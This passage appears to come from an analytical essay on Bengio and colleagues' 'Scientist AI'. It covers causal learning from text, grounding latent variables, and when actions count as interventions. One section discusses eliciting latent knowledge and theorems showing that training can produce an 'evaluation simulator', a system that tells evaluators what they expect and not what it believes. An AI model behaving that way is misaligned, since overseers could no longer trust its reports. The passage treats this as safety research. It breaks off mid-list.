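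One of their examples concerns chocolate and Nobel prizes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a country is rich. A rich country has many laureates if a second coin lands heads, and eats a lot of chocolate if a third coin lands heads. Poor countries have few laureates and eat little chocolate. A quarter of all countries have many laureates, but among those that eat a lot of chocolate, half do. If somebody made every country eat a lot of chocolate, the proportion with many laureates would still be a quarter. Data on chocolate and prizes alone cannot establish this, but someone who reads in an encyclopedia that chocolate has no effect on prizes can work it out immediately.

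Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. They tested models on chains of causes, asking, for example, whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of these questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. They suspected that GPT-4's training data included an earlier version of their paper, but they could not prove it.

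*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* restated the view in 2025, describing the models' causal reasoning as "parasitic on centuries of human causal talk". *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) accepts that a language model has not learned about causes by experimenting, but argues that the patterns it has absorbed from scientific text reflect real causal structure because the writers understood that structure. This seems a fair description of where the knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show whether a model can go beyond what the writers knew.

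If the predictor's variable refers to inflammation when its answers match the effects that interventions on inflammation would have, an answer learned from a textbook is as good as one learned in a laboratory. Zečević and colleagues themselves say that where a causal fact comes from does not matter when judging whether a model can answer a particular question. The serious worry is about questions whose answers are not in the text the predictor learned from.

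Forecasts of unpublished experiments test this more directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked for the size of each effect. The results became public only after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast. The models' forecast ranges also contained the reported effects about as often as they should have.

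The models could not have been reciting these results. They were probably blending the results of similar trials to some extent, as a defender of the parrots argument could say, but a blend that predicts the effects of new interventions is useful causal knowledge. A more important limitation is that Vivalt's questions were about named treatments and measured outcomes, so good forecasts of what a cash grant does to school enrolment are only indirect evidence that a model's hidden variables are the right ones.

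Forecasts are less accurate in some other fields. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much each of 269 proposed changes would improve or worsen a machine-learning program. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. The squared correlation (R²) between its predictions and the results was 0.49 overall and ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 on individual tasks. Every model underestimated the large effects. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help people choose which experiments to run but cannot yet replace running them.

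More experimental records seem to help models predict results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) proposed that models could acquire a researcher's intuition by reading far more papers than any person could. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters learned, without running any experiments, from 11,488 pairs of research ideas, each labelled with the idea that had done better on a benchmark. They then picked the winners of new pairs more accurately than much larger frontier models did.

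The nexiom task is further evidence against pure recitation. The right objects changed from one trial to the next, so no training text could have contained the answers. GPT-5, released in 2025, identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of the 24 trials where the machine needed all the nexioms, compared with 34 of 51 people. Both GPT-5 and the people chose their own tests, so the result shows that GPT-5 could interpret experiments, but not that it could interpret a log of someone else's experiments equally well.

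Other results suggest that whether a passively trained model relies only on causes depends on its training objective. *CausalNTP* (2026) proves that ordinary next-word training alone does not produce such a model, whether or not the text presents events in causal order. It proposes an additional objective, also passive, that trains the model to make the same prediction from facts in a non-causal order as it does when they are in causal order. The simplest network that achieves this relies only on the direct causes of what it predicts.

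Questions about what would have happened in a particular case are harder. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes language models' failures to two separate difficulties, noticing that the question has changed the situation and then reasoning consistently about the changed situation. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) finds that language models can answer such questions from examples in a prompt, and that varied training data was a key factor in the success of the Transformers trained for the study.

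### What inherited experiments leave out

Nobody has run most possible experiments. No researcher will randomly assign people to twenty years of poor sleep, and some hidden variables can't be changed by any known drug or device. For such questions, a predictor must rely on theory, natural variation or its prior. If several models remain tied, reading more reports of other experiments may not separate them. Bengio and colleagues compare the predictor's possible overconfidence to people's overconfidence in well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach previously untested conditions.

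Even when people run an experiment, its result may not reach the predictor. Suppose 20 teams independently test a drug that has no effect on fever. Each has a 5% chance of getting a positive result by luck, and teams publish only positive results, so on average one paper appears. Suppose also that a trial of a drug that works has an 80% chance of a positive result. A reader who thinks only one team ran a trial will conclude that the paper favours the drug by 80 to 5, or 16 to 1. But a reader who knows about all 20 trials would expect about 16 papers if the drug worked, so seeing only one is evidence against the drug by more than 400 billion to 1.

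Registries of planned trials are therefore valuable to a passive reader. The Scientist AI records a published result as something that somebody reported, so a causal model can include the tendency to report successes. But the model still needs evidence of how many trials there were. Vivalt used the registrations behind 39 papers to obtain 14,103 questions that a result might answer, but could match only 5,307 of them to reported results. A language model drew up the list, so the researchers may never have meant to answer many of the others. Still, someone who read only the papers would not know that those questions existed.

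Vague descriptions cause trouble even when everyone publishes. Bansal and colleagues had two AI models carry out the same 66 ideas. The results were close in 58 cases, and precise ideas gave the same result whichever model carried them out. Some open-ended ideas, such as a suggestion to use additional data without specifying which, turned into different experiments. A report with such a description supports a causal claim, but the reader can't tell exactly what the claim is about. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when trial protocols were longer, as we would expect if such details matter. Thomas adds that deciding which real manipulation counts as do(X = x) is always a conjecture, and a vague report gives the reader little to check it against.

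Finally, a result may not transfer to a new setting. Suppose a drug lowers fever by 1 degree in patients under 60 and by 0.4 degrees in older ones. A trial in which 80% of patients are under 60 will find an average effect of 0.88 degrees. On a ward where only 30% are under 60, the average effect will be 0.58 degrees. A reader can calculate the ward's average only if the trial reports the effect for each age group. Many other differences between patients might matter as much as age.

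Vivalt's comparison with older data suggests that even a careful average of past experiments can be a mediocre guide to the next one. For 47 combinations of a development programme and an outcome, Vivalt predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same combination. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations. This is larger than the error of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts, but the two sets of studies are too different for a direct comparison.

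Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share its mechanism with some past variable. This requirement reflects the idea that causal laws stay the same over time, and it lets the predictor apply what it learned from old data. But it does not specify which past patients are the right ones to learn from. If everyone in the trials was under 60, the mechanism for a patient of 80 may be one the trials never tested.

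### The informative-data requirement

Bengio and colleagues address gaps in the data by requiring that the dataset eventually contain everything observable statements could reveal about the causal model. They state this using mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let W be the causal model, Dₙ the dataset of n records, and O the set of observable variables. The requirement is that

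I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞.

A statement counts as observable if it might enter the data directly, or if its truth follows from statements that might. People's thoughts and intentions do not count as observable, so the predictor can only estimate their probability.

How much this requires depends on what people do. Suppose the only uncertainty is which of the two models of sleep and inflammation is true, and they are equally probable, so there is one bit of uncertainty. If researchers are certain to run a large trial that sets people's sleep at random, the observable variables will contain almost all of that bit, and the dataset must eventually contain it too. If nobody ever sets anyone's sleep, a dataset that leaves the two models equally probable still satisfies the requirement.

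The requirement fails if researchers run the trial but don't share the results, provided the results had some chance of entering the data and nothing else reveals the answer. It therefore assumes that people will share what they find, but not that they will run any particular experiment.

It also assumes unlimited data, but any real predictor will have a finite dataset. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not establish whether such a dataset contains enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant dangers.

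## Connecting a recovered variable to its name

Suppose a learner has all the data the identifiability theorems require. It has recovered every hidden variable in the medical records, apart from numbering and scale, and the causal arrows between them are correct. It can forecast what happens when variable 7 falls. But a doctor who asks what happens when inflammation falls still needs to know whether variable 7 is inflammation.

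### Where names can come from

There are 3,628,800 ways to give ten names to ten hidden variables. Someone who knows some medicine can use the causal graph to rule out many of them. If the learner has found two variables with an arrow between them, a person who knows that infection causes inflammation can name both. But if infection also causes fatigue, inflammation and fatigue have the same position in the graph, and swapping their names doesn't change how well the model fits the unnamed data.

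Labels can settle whether variable 7 or variable 8 is inflammation. Suppose a rheumatologist examines some of the patients, writes "inflamed" or "not inflamed", and is right 90% of the time. Patients for whom both variables are high don't help us choose between them. But if variable 7 is high, variable 8 is low, and the rheumatologist writes "inflamed", the odds that variable 7 is inflammation rise by a factor of 9. Three such patients raise the odds by a factor of 729.

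A shared measurement can also connect a variable to its name. If a scan responds to inflammation and to nothing else in the model, then the variable that drives the scan is inflammation. A drug trial report can supply the name too, if it describes the drug as reducing inflammation. In all these cases, people had already connected the word to the thing.

However, a variable for what the rheumatologist would write fits the labels even better than inflammation does, because it also predicts the rheumatologist's mistakes.

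A Scientist AI has too many variables for people to label by hand, because it has one for every property of the world that someone could describe briefly in natural language. Bengio (2025) explained in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that in most probabilistic models, an observed variable gets its meaning from examples that people supply. In a Scientist AI, the description has to supply the meaning instead. Bengio expects the system to handle new descriptions because it has seen other properties described in the same language.

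### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that text cannot supply meaning. It defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what speakers use it to communicate, which is about something outside language. It argues that a system trained only on form lacks the data to learn that relation.

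Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies very well, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, but it couldn't pick out a coconut from a group of objects. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

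The bear part of the argument is less convincing now that later language models give sensible answers to such questions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) makes the argument without the bear. In that version, the octopus may reply so well that the humans never notice the octopus, but its messages still mean nothing to it.

Whether this matters depends on how we define meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds Bender and Koller's argument convincing under some definitions but not all. If meaning has to relate language to something outside it, then a translation system trained only on text has no access to meaning, even if it builds a rich model of the world and uses it to translate. Many users would be satisfied with such a system. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) grants that a language model alone cannot carry out instructions in the world, but argues that it could in principle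 learn from text to master language much as people do.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some philosophers answer the octopus argument another way, by pointing to correspondences between the structure of a model's representations and the structure of the world. As evidence of this kind, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that representations learned from text alone and from images alone align closely after a simple linear transformation, so the word "coconut" ends up near pictures of coconuts.

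Someone still has to find the transformation, usually by using some matching pairs of words and pictures. Structure alone leaves some of the freedom to relabel that Newman found in Russell's theory, but a limited number of pairs can fix the names of many other things. Similarly, text could supply most of a predictor's structure, and a smaller number of fixed points outside the text could attach that structure to the world.

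The Scientist AI is better placed than the octopus because its data include instrument readings. These also reach it as text, but a thermometer's reading depends on the patient's temperature, not on what anyone wanted to say. The doctor who asks the questions can already recognise an inflamed knee, so the predictor only has to assign the right probability to each sentence.

### What comparisons between expressions can teach

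Bender and Koller also imagine training a system on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They argue that it could not learn what the programs do. One objection is that the code includes tests. Programmers usually write tests they expect to pass, so a line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" shows that two expressions have the same value.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from unlimited comparisons of this kind. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can recover which expressions are equal. It numbers all possible strings in a fixed order and gives each expression the number of the first string with the same value. If the list begins with the empty string, numbered 0,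 followed by the digits 0 to 9, then "4" and "2+2" both get the number 5.

That 5 is only a position in a list. The learner can identify which expressions are equal, but nothing connects its 5 to the number four. This is harmless here because people can ask whether "2+2" equals "4" without ever seeing the 5. The causal theorems leave a similar freedom to relabel variables.

The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programs that check whether various numbers n are less than a secret number m. If m is infinite, the answer is always yes. A learner that has checked every n up to 1,000 can't distinguish an infinite m from m = 1,001. The same problem arises however many values the learner checks, so no procedure can get every case right.

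This result matters less for a predictor that gives probabilities, since it can be useful without being certain about m. Merrill and colleagues point out that their definition of success allows no errors. They don't prove anything about natural languages, but they expect these to be harder than code.

### Facts, reports and the "x is true" variable

Bengio and colleagues try to supply fixed points through the sorting step, which separates factual observations from communication acts, as in these examples.

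| Raw source | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer log | The ward thermometer read 39.2°C at 8:00 on 3 March | Factual observation |
| A doctor's note | Dr Lee wrote on 3 March that the knee was inflamed | Communication act |
| A Flat Earth Society web page | The society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward | Communication act |
| A greeting | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Communication act |

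Even scientific theories that people put forward count as communication acts, so the system can learn from a false claim without accepting it. Knowing who made the claim, where and when helps the predictor learn whom to believe.

The predictor therefore has two kinds of sentence that use the same words, such as "The knee was inflamed" and "Dr Lee wrote that the knee was inflamed". A user can ask whether the knee was inflamed or whether Dr Lee wrote that it was. But outside science and mathematics, nearly all the records are communication acts, so for many subjects the predictor may rarely be trained on a factual sentence and may not learn how to treat one.

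The rule that a report of a claim x must introduce "x is true" as a latent variable is meant to solve this. Suppose half the knees in a clinic are inflamed, and Dr Lee writes "inflamed" for 90% of those and 10% of the others. If Dr Lee writes "inflamed" about a knee, the probability that it is inflamed is 90%. If an equally accurate nurse independently writes "not inflamed" about the same knee, the probability returns to 50%. Training can adjust the probabilities the predictor gives to "the knee is inflamed" according to how well they help explain the notes, even if nobody ever recorded the knee's state as a fact.

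The rule guarantees that there is a variable named "The knee was inflamed", but not that the variable behaves like inflammation. The calculation would be the same if the variable stood for swelling, provided swelling were as common as inflammation and had the same relation to the notes.

### Semantic anchoring and its two assumptions

Semantic anchoring is supposed to connect a recovered variable to its name. The same words name both a fact and the content of claims about it, so Bengio and colleagues expect a single shared representation to compress the data most effectively. A hidden second meaning would lengthen the predictor's description of the data.

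Suppose the predictor treated "inflamed" as meaning "swollen". It would need a special explanation for notes that say "swollen but not inflamed", for scans that show inflammation without swelling, and for drugs that reduce one but not the other. If there were a thousand such exceptions and each took ten bits to describe, this interpretation would need 10,000 extra bits, and a prior that halves an interpretation's probability with each extra bit would practically rule it out.

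A reading that changes every sentence in the same way is much harder to exclude. Suppose the predictor reads every "x" as "experts believe x". This takes one short rule, however many sentences it covers. The reading stays consistent across paraphrases and translations, because experts who believe a sentence generally believe its translation, and experts mostly avoid contradicting themselves. Agreement among texts makes up much of the evidence for anchoring, but it hardly counts against this reading.

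Bengio and colleagues make two assumptions here, one of which is that, with enough data, the causal models with most of the posterior probability will typically give facts a central role in explaining the records. They argue that human beliefs generally have causes in the world, so facts come before reports in the causal order. They also argue that one fact can explain what people said in many different contexts, and that facts constrain one another, whereas two communication acts can both occur even if they contradict each other.

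These are good reasons to expect the models to contain variables for facts, but they don't show that the right sentences name those variables. A model might have one variable for the true effect of a drug and another for experts' opinion of it, but with the names swapped.

The other assumption, which concerns names more directly, is that with enough data and computation the predictor will have "semantic coverage", meaning it won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a sentence unless the data deductively warrant doing so. Even a predictor that gave the intended reading and the "experts believe" reading 50% each would meet this standard, and its answers would blend the two. Bengio and colleagues want such uncertainty to make the system more cautious, so if one plausible reading implies serious harm, that reading should raise the estimated risk.

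They support this assumption by citing the competence of existing language models, anchoring, and the way sentences get their meaning from their parts. But they describe both assumptions as premises of the framework, not proven consequences of it, and say that developers should test them in any real system. Their claim that the predictor will be accurate depends on the assumption about meaning. When someone asked Bengio after his talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named the possibility that the meanings of latent variables drift. He said he had arguments that they shouldn't, but couldn't completely rule it out.

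### Does compound C lower blood pressure?

An invented example shows what can distinguish a fact from a belief about it. Twelve experts write that compound C lowers blood pressure, and a predictor has a variable named "C lowers blood pressure". The variable is true on the fact reading if C lowers blood pressure, and on the belief reading if experts believe it does. For simplicity, assume that the variable is true on both readings, and that each expert then has a 90% chance of writing that C lowers blood pressure, whichever reading is correct.

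Doctors also give C to three patients and measure a clear fall in blood pressure in each. On the fact reading, each patient had an 80% chance of such a fall. The simplest belief model has no variable for what C does to the body, so it assigns each patient the 20% chance they would have had without the drug.

| Evidence | Probability on the fact reading | Probability on the belief reading | Ratio |
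|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert's report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Each measured fall | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| All twelve reports and three falls | 0.9¹² × 0.8³ | 0.9¹² × 0.2³ | 64 |

If the readings start with even odds, the evidence favours the fact reading by 64 to 1. All of that evidence comes from the three measurements, and ten thousand more reports of the same kind would not change the odds.

If nobody had measured anything, the odds would depend entirely on the prior, which favours the shorter reading. It isn't obvious which reading is shorter. "Experts believe that C lowers blood pressure" is a longer phrase than "C lowers blood pressure", but the belief model can be simpler because it doesn't need to explain how C affects the body or how the experts found out.

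The 64 to 1 ratio also overstates the evidence for the fact reading, because the belief model ignores the connection that experts' opinions usually have with the facts. Suppose a better belief model includes a separate variable for C's real effect and assumes that experts are right about 75% of the compounds they endorse. The probability of three clear falls is then 0.75 × 0.8³ + 0.25 × 0.2³, or about 0.386, compared with 0.512 on the fact reading. The ratio drops to about 1.33, and even unlimited measurements of C could not raise it above 4/3.

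Cases in which experts are wrong are much more informative. Suppose they also endorse compound D, but a large trial finds that it has no effect. The designers of the sorting step, who can give some scientific statements factual status, enter "Compound D does not lower blood pressure" as a fact before the experts change their minds. On the belief reading, this sentence would mean that experts believe D does not lower blood pressure, which is false. If the sorting step rarely makes mistakes, this one record is strong evidence against the belief reading. It is also evidence against that reading for compounds nobody has measured, since the reading was supposed to apply to every sentence.

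But the belief reading can be kept by adding an exception. In the predictor, "x" might mean the fact itself wherever somebody has settled the matter by measurement, and "experts believe x" everywhere else. This reading fits every factual record, including the one about D, so only its extra length counts against it. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, a prior that halves with every bit puts the odds at about a million to one against it. The odds against it could be much lower if the predictor's internal language has a short expression for what people have measured.

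### The theorems on eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a closely related problem that they called eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe.

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem mathematically. An honest system gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. An evaluator forms their own best guess and awards one point if the system's answer matches it. An evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator would consider true.

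The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will conclude. For example, suppose an engineer checking programs overlooks one kind of bug 70% of the time. A system that detects the bug would earn 0.3 points on average for reporting it and 0.7 for calling the program correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system, meaning one that always earns the highest expected reward, is an evaluation simulator. Mistakes that the system can't predict need not have this effect.

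Friedl and colleagues' other theorem applies even if the evaluator is always right in training. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation, an honest system and a simulator both get full marks in training and differ only later. A training strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem shows that a strategy indifferent between all robustly capable systems may produce the simulator, but Friedl and colleagues do not say how likely this is.

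They state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI, and cite the 2025 proposal. The fuller 2026 design makes it possible to check whether the theorems' conditions hold.

### Whether the Scientist AI escapes

The theorem about learnable mistakes doesn't seem to apply to ordinary reports, because nobody grades the predictor's answers against their own opinion. If doctors regularly mistake fluid in a knee for inflammation, the data correctly record that they wrote "inflamed". A predictor can learn this habit and forecast the next doctor's note without making the same mistake about the knee.

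But the sorting step can reintroduce learnable mistakes. Suppose one ward's thermometer reads a degree too high, and the step enters "The patient's temperature was 39°C" as a fact whenever the thermometer shows 39. The Bayesian posterior will then assign probability 1 to a false statement, and so will a predictor that matches it. Entering "The thermometer read 39°C" instead would avoid the problem.

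The design has an advantage here because the theorem about perfect feedback requires indifference. The training target of Bengio and colleagues, the posterior Pₙ, gives one probability even for questions nobody can check. If an honest predictor and a simulator disagree about any question, they can't both match Pₙ, so a strategy that reached the minimum would not be indifferent between them.

But Pₙ may not be the predictor we want. If the records fit the fact reading and the patched reading equally well, only the prior can separate them, and a neutral prior would leave them at even odds. Suppose the evidence gives an unmeasured compound a 60% chance of working, and there is a 95% chance that experts believe it works. The predictor would then answer 77.5%, the average of the two. The prior therefore has to favour the intended reading.

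Real training also stops before it reaches the minimum. Suppose expert opinion and the posterior differ on only one training question in 10,000, where a simulator answers 90% and the posterior is 10%. If the simulator is perfect otherwise, its average squared error is 0.64/10,000, or 0.000064. Developers who accept an average error of 0.001 would accept the simulator. They could give such questions more weight if they knew which ones they were, but they usually can't calculate the posterior to check. For all they know, training might produce either predictor, so the indifference condition could hold in practice.

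A better scoring rule wouldn't solve this. As Friedl and colleagues note, proper scoring rules need the true outcome as well as the forecast, and an unmeasured compound has no recorded outcome. (They also define honesty for systems that assert a single answer, so applying their theorems to a predictor that reports probabilities takes some adaptation.)

Latent-variable training helps more, because the predictor's probabilities for related statements must be consistent. Suppose a simulator assigns 90% to "Compound D lowers blood pressure", and 90% to "D relaxes the arteries" if D lowers blood pressure. It must then assign at least 81% to "D relaxes the arteries". If measurements of arteries make it very unlikely that D relaxes them, the simulator must either be inconsistent or contradict the evidence, and the training objective penalises both. But if the experts' mistaken beliefs are consistent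 with one another and nobody has measured any of the related quantities, the simulator can avoid these penalties.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A network might contain beliefs that it can't express as sentences. In his talk, Bengio argued for a weaker guarantee that, with enough data and computation, people could trust the system when it was highly confident, though it might still fail to reveal something it knew. That guarantee also depends on sentences having the same meaning for the predictor as for its users.

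The theorems of Friedl and colleagues assume that every variable has a unique name, that each question refers to exactly one variable, and that the developers and the system have the same variables, so they don't address misreadings. Their simulator therefore interprets a question about compound D correctly and gives the experts' answer anyway. A predictor with the belief reading might give the same answer while honestly reporting what it takes the sentence to mean. Nobody could tell the two apart from that answer alone, but training that made systems honest would correct only the simulator. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be if nothing in the system's model corresponded to what the question was about.

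## Deciding when a real action counts as an intervention

Suppose the predictor has the right variables with the right names, and in its model fever falls by one unit for each unit of inflammation a drug removes. A doctor tries a new drug, and inflammation falls by one unit but fever falls by two. Either the model is wrong, or the drug also acted on something else, such as the infection. By definition, do(X = x) changes only one mechanism in the model, but someone has to decide which intervention in the model, if any, corresponds to giving a real drug.

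### Omar and Sofia

The numbers in the two models of inflammation (A) and poor sleep (B) come from a dialogue by Jørgensen and colleagues. The rest of that dialogue is about deciding when a real action counts as an intervention. In it, Omar has measured A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

Omar's first action leaves B with a variance of 7, so Sofia asks him to try again. After his second, B is exactly 5 but A is exactly 1, and Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. After his third, B is 5 and A has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Sofia says she was right.

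Sofia's prediction could not have failed, because she accepted an attempt as an intervention on B alone only if A kept its usual distribution, which was also what she predicted. A colleague who believed that B causes A could have used the same rule. The colleague's model predicts a mean of 2.5 for A, so the colleague would have rejected the third attempt, reasoning that Omar must have disturbed A, and waited for one in which the mean was 2.5.

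Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, mention a real dispute of this kind, the nineteenth-century controversy between Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet over whether life can arise spontaneously. Heating air, passing it through sulphuric acid or filtering it through cotton was supposed to remove every living thing. But a believer in spontaneous generation could say that the treatment had also destroyed whatever lifeless component of the air produces life.

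### Why a natural rule is circular

Jørgensen and colleagues turn Sofia's practice into a precise rule. An action counts as a given intervention if it gives the targeted variables the distributions the intervention specifies, leaves every other variable's relation to its causes unchanged, and creates no dependence that the causal graph rules out. This rule repeats the mathematical definition of an intervention, so an action satisfies it exactly when the results match the model's prediction. Every model that fits the observational data, including both models of A and B, therefore passes every experiment.

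A better rule would ideally have four properties:

- An action whose results match the model's prediction for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates a dependence the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

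Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule with all four properties is circular. If an action changes the data at all, such a rule classifies it the same way Sofia's does.

To prove this, suppose an action counts as setting B to 5. Its results are consistent with the graph, so some intervention in the model reproduces them exactly, even if it has to alter every variable. Because the match is exact, the action also counts as that intervention. Adding that intervention to the list doesn't stop the action from counting as setting B to 5. But one action can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so the model's prediction for setting B to 5 must match the results.

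Experiments still work in practice because scientists restrict what counts as an intervention through protocols, background knowledge and conventions that they often leave unstated. In a drug trial, for example, everyone agrees that a coin toss can serve as an intervention on who gets the drug. Baumgartner and Drouet argue that this agreement can't rest only on Woodward's interventionist definition of a cause. To show that the toss affects treatment, we would need an intervention on the toss, then another to show that the first one affected the toss, and so on forever. The justification has to come from other causal knowledge, such as that the toss comes before the treatment, is correlated with it, and is unrelated to how ill the patients are.

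Even then, the coin toss shows what happens when patients take the drug, but not that the drug changed only their inflammation.

### Total cholesterol

Sometimes no action can count as the right intervention on a variable, because the variable has no single effect. The standard example is total cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts experiments that assigned patients to different diets to find out how total cholesterol affects heart disease. Some found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it, and the diets changed the two differently.

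In a simplified version by Jørgensen and colleagues, LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a heart disease score has mean 2 × LDL − HDL. Patients with one more unit of total cholesterol, LDL + HDL, have on average half a unit more of each kind, so their score is on average 2 × ½ − ½ = 0.5 higher. Someone who measures only total cholesterol will find this difference, and a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease will therefore predict that raising it by one unit raises the score by 0.5 on average.

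| Change made | Total cholesterol | Heart disease score |
|---|---|---|
| LDL up 1 | Up 1 | Up 2 |
| HDL up 1 | Up 1 | Down 1 |
| Both up ½ | Up 1 | Up 0.5 |
| LDL up 3, HDL down 2 | Up 1 | Up 8 |

Raising total cholesterol by one unit can change the score by any amount, depending on the mixture. More data would not help, and *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that the ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error. Reversing the causal arrow doesn't help either. If heart disease caused total cholesterol, an action that raised the score by 1 should raise total cholesterol by 1/6. But raising LDL by half a unit raises the score by 1 and total cholesterol by 1/2.

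Any laboratory can measure total cholesterol, so the term still refers to something. But total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease for the predictor to get right. Sofia could defend the figure of 0.5 by accepting only diets that raise LDL and HDL equally and blaming every other result on a badly chosen diet.

A more honest defence is to say in advance how people will make the change. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires anyone who builds such a model to do this. They might, for instance, allow only a few diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) adopts a general convention of setting a coarse variable by drawing the underlying quantities at random from the values that normally accompany the chosen one. This convention gives 0.5 for total cholesterol and makes that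 number meaningful, but a doctor can use it only if some diet changes cholesterol in that way.

Changing a variable such as a sum can have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines consider a case where heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so the mix of HDL and LDL doesn't matter. Changing the total would still have no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone.

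Natural variation has the same problem as diets. Economists and epidemiologists often use an instrument, something that shifts a treatment at random and affects the outcome only through that treatment. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) examines what this method measures when the treatment is an aggregate, such as years of education, national income or calories eaten. Suppose a gene raises LDL by 0.9 and HDL by 0.1. The method would estimate the effect of total cholesterol as 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 per unit. That figure is right only for a drug that changes LDL and HDL in the same proportions as the gene. Tsao and colleagues conclude that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some rule, stated or not, for how its parts change.

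Poor sleep may be a variable of this kind. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) notes that the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so nobody can change one of them alone. An extra hour of sleep taken from exercise might affect inflammation differently from an hour taken from work. Inflammation could itself be an aggregate, if different drugs reduce it in different tissues.

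### Ways out of the circle

To avoid the circularity, a rule must lack at least one of the four properties. Allowing actions to create new dependencies is not enough by itself, because every model with an arrow between each pair of variables would still pass. Jørgensen and colleagues also construct a rule that depends on which interventions are under consideration, but they don't expect it to be useful and give more attention to three others.

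One rule is to accept only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from all its causes. An action can then match a model's prediction for an imperfect intervention without counting as that intervention. Under this rule, a diet can refute the total cholesterol model. If the diet raises LDL by one unit, it counts as raising total cholesterol by one unit, and the score rises by 2 instead of the 0.5 the model predicts. The experimenter doesn't need to know that LDL and HDL exist.

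Under this rule, however, many ordinary actions no longer test the model properly. A drug that halves the effect of infection on inflammation doesn't count as an intervention, so giving it doesn't test the model. An action that cuts one variable off from its causes and merely alters another may count as an intervention on the first alone, and so refute a correct model. The rule also lets some wrong models survive a good trial. Suppose researchers randomly assign people's sleep and inflammation doesn't change. Someone who believes that poor sleep causes inflammation can say that the trial must have cut inflammation off from sleep, and that follows from the rule. Only a trial that changed inflammation could refute that person's model.

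Another rule treats every action as an intervention on a single variable, so an action that sets B to 5 counts as an intervention on B alone, whatever else it does. Under this rule, the sleep trial does refute the model in which poor sleep causes inflammation. But Omar's second attempt, which also set A to 1, refutes Sofia's model, even though the dialogue assumes that A causes B. Any drug with a side effect could refute a correct model in the same way.

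This rule can even reverse a causal arrow. Suppose half of all patients have inflammation, and inflammation causes poor sleep, so 60% of those with it sleep badly and 40% of the others do. Suppose also that hospital staff can do only four things, all of them clumsy:

- keep everyone awake, which also gives 60% of them inflammation
- make everyone sleep well, which leaves 40% with inflammation
- give everyone inflammation, while half sleep badly
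- cure everyone's inflammation, while half sleep badly

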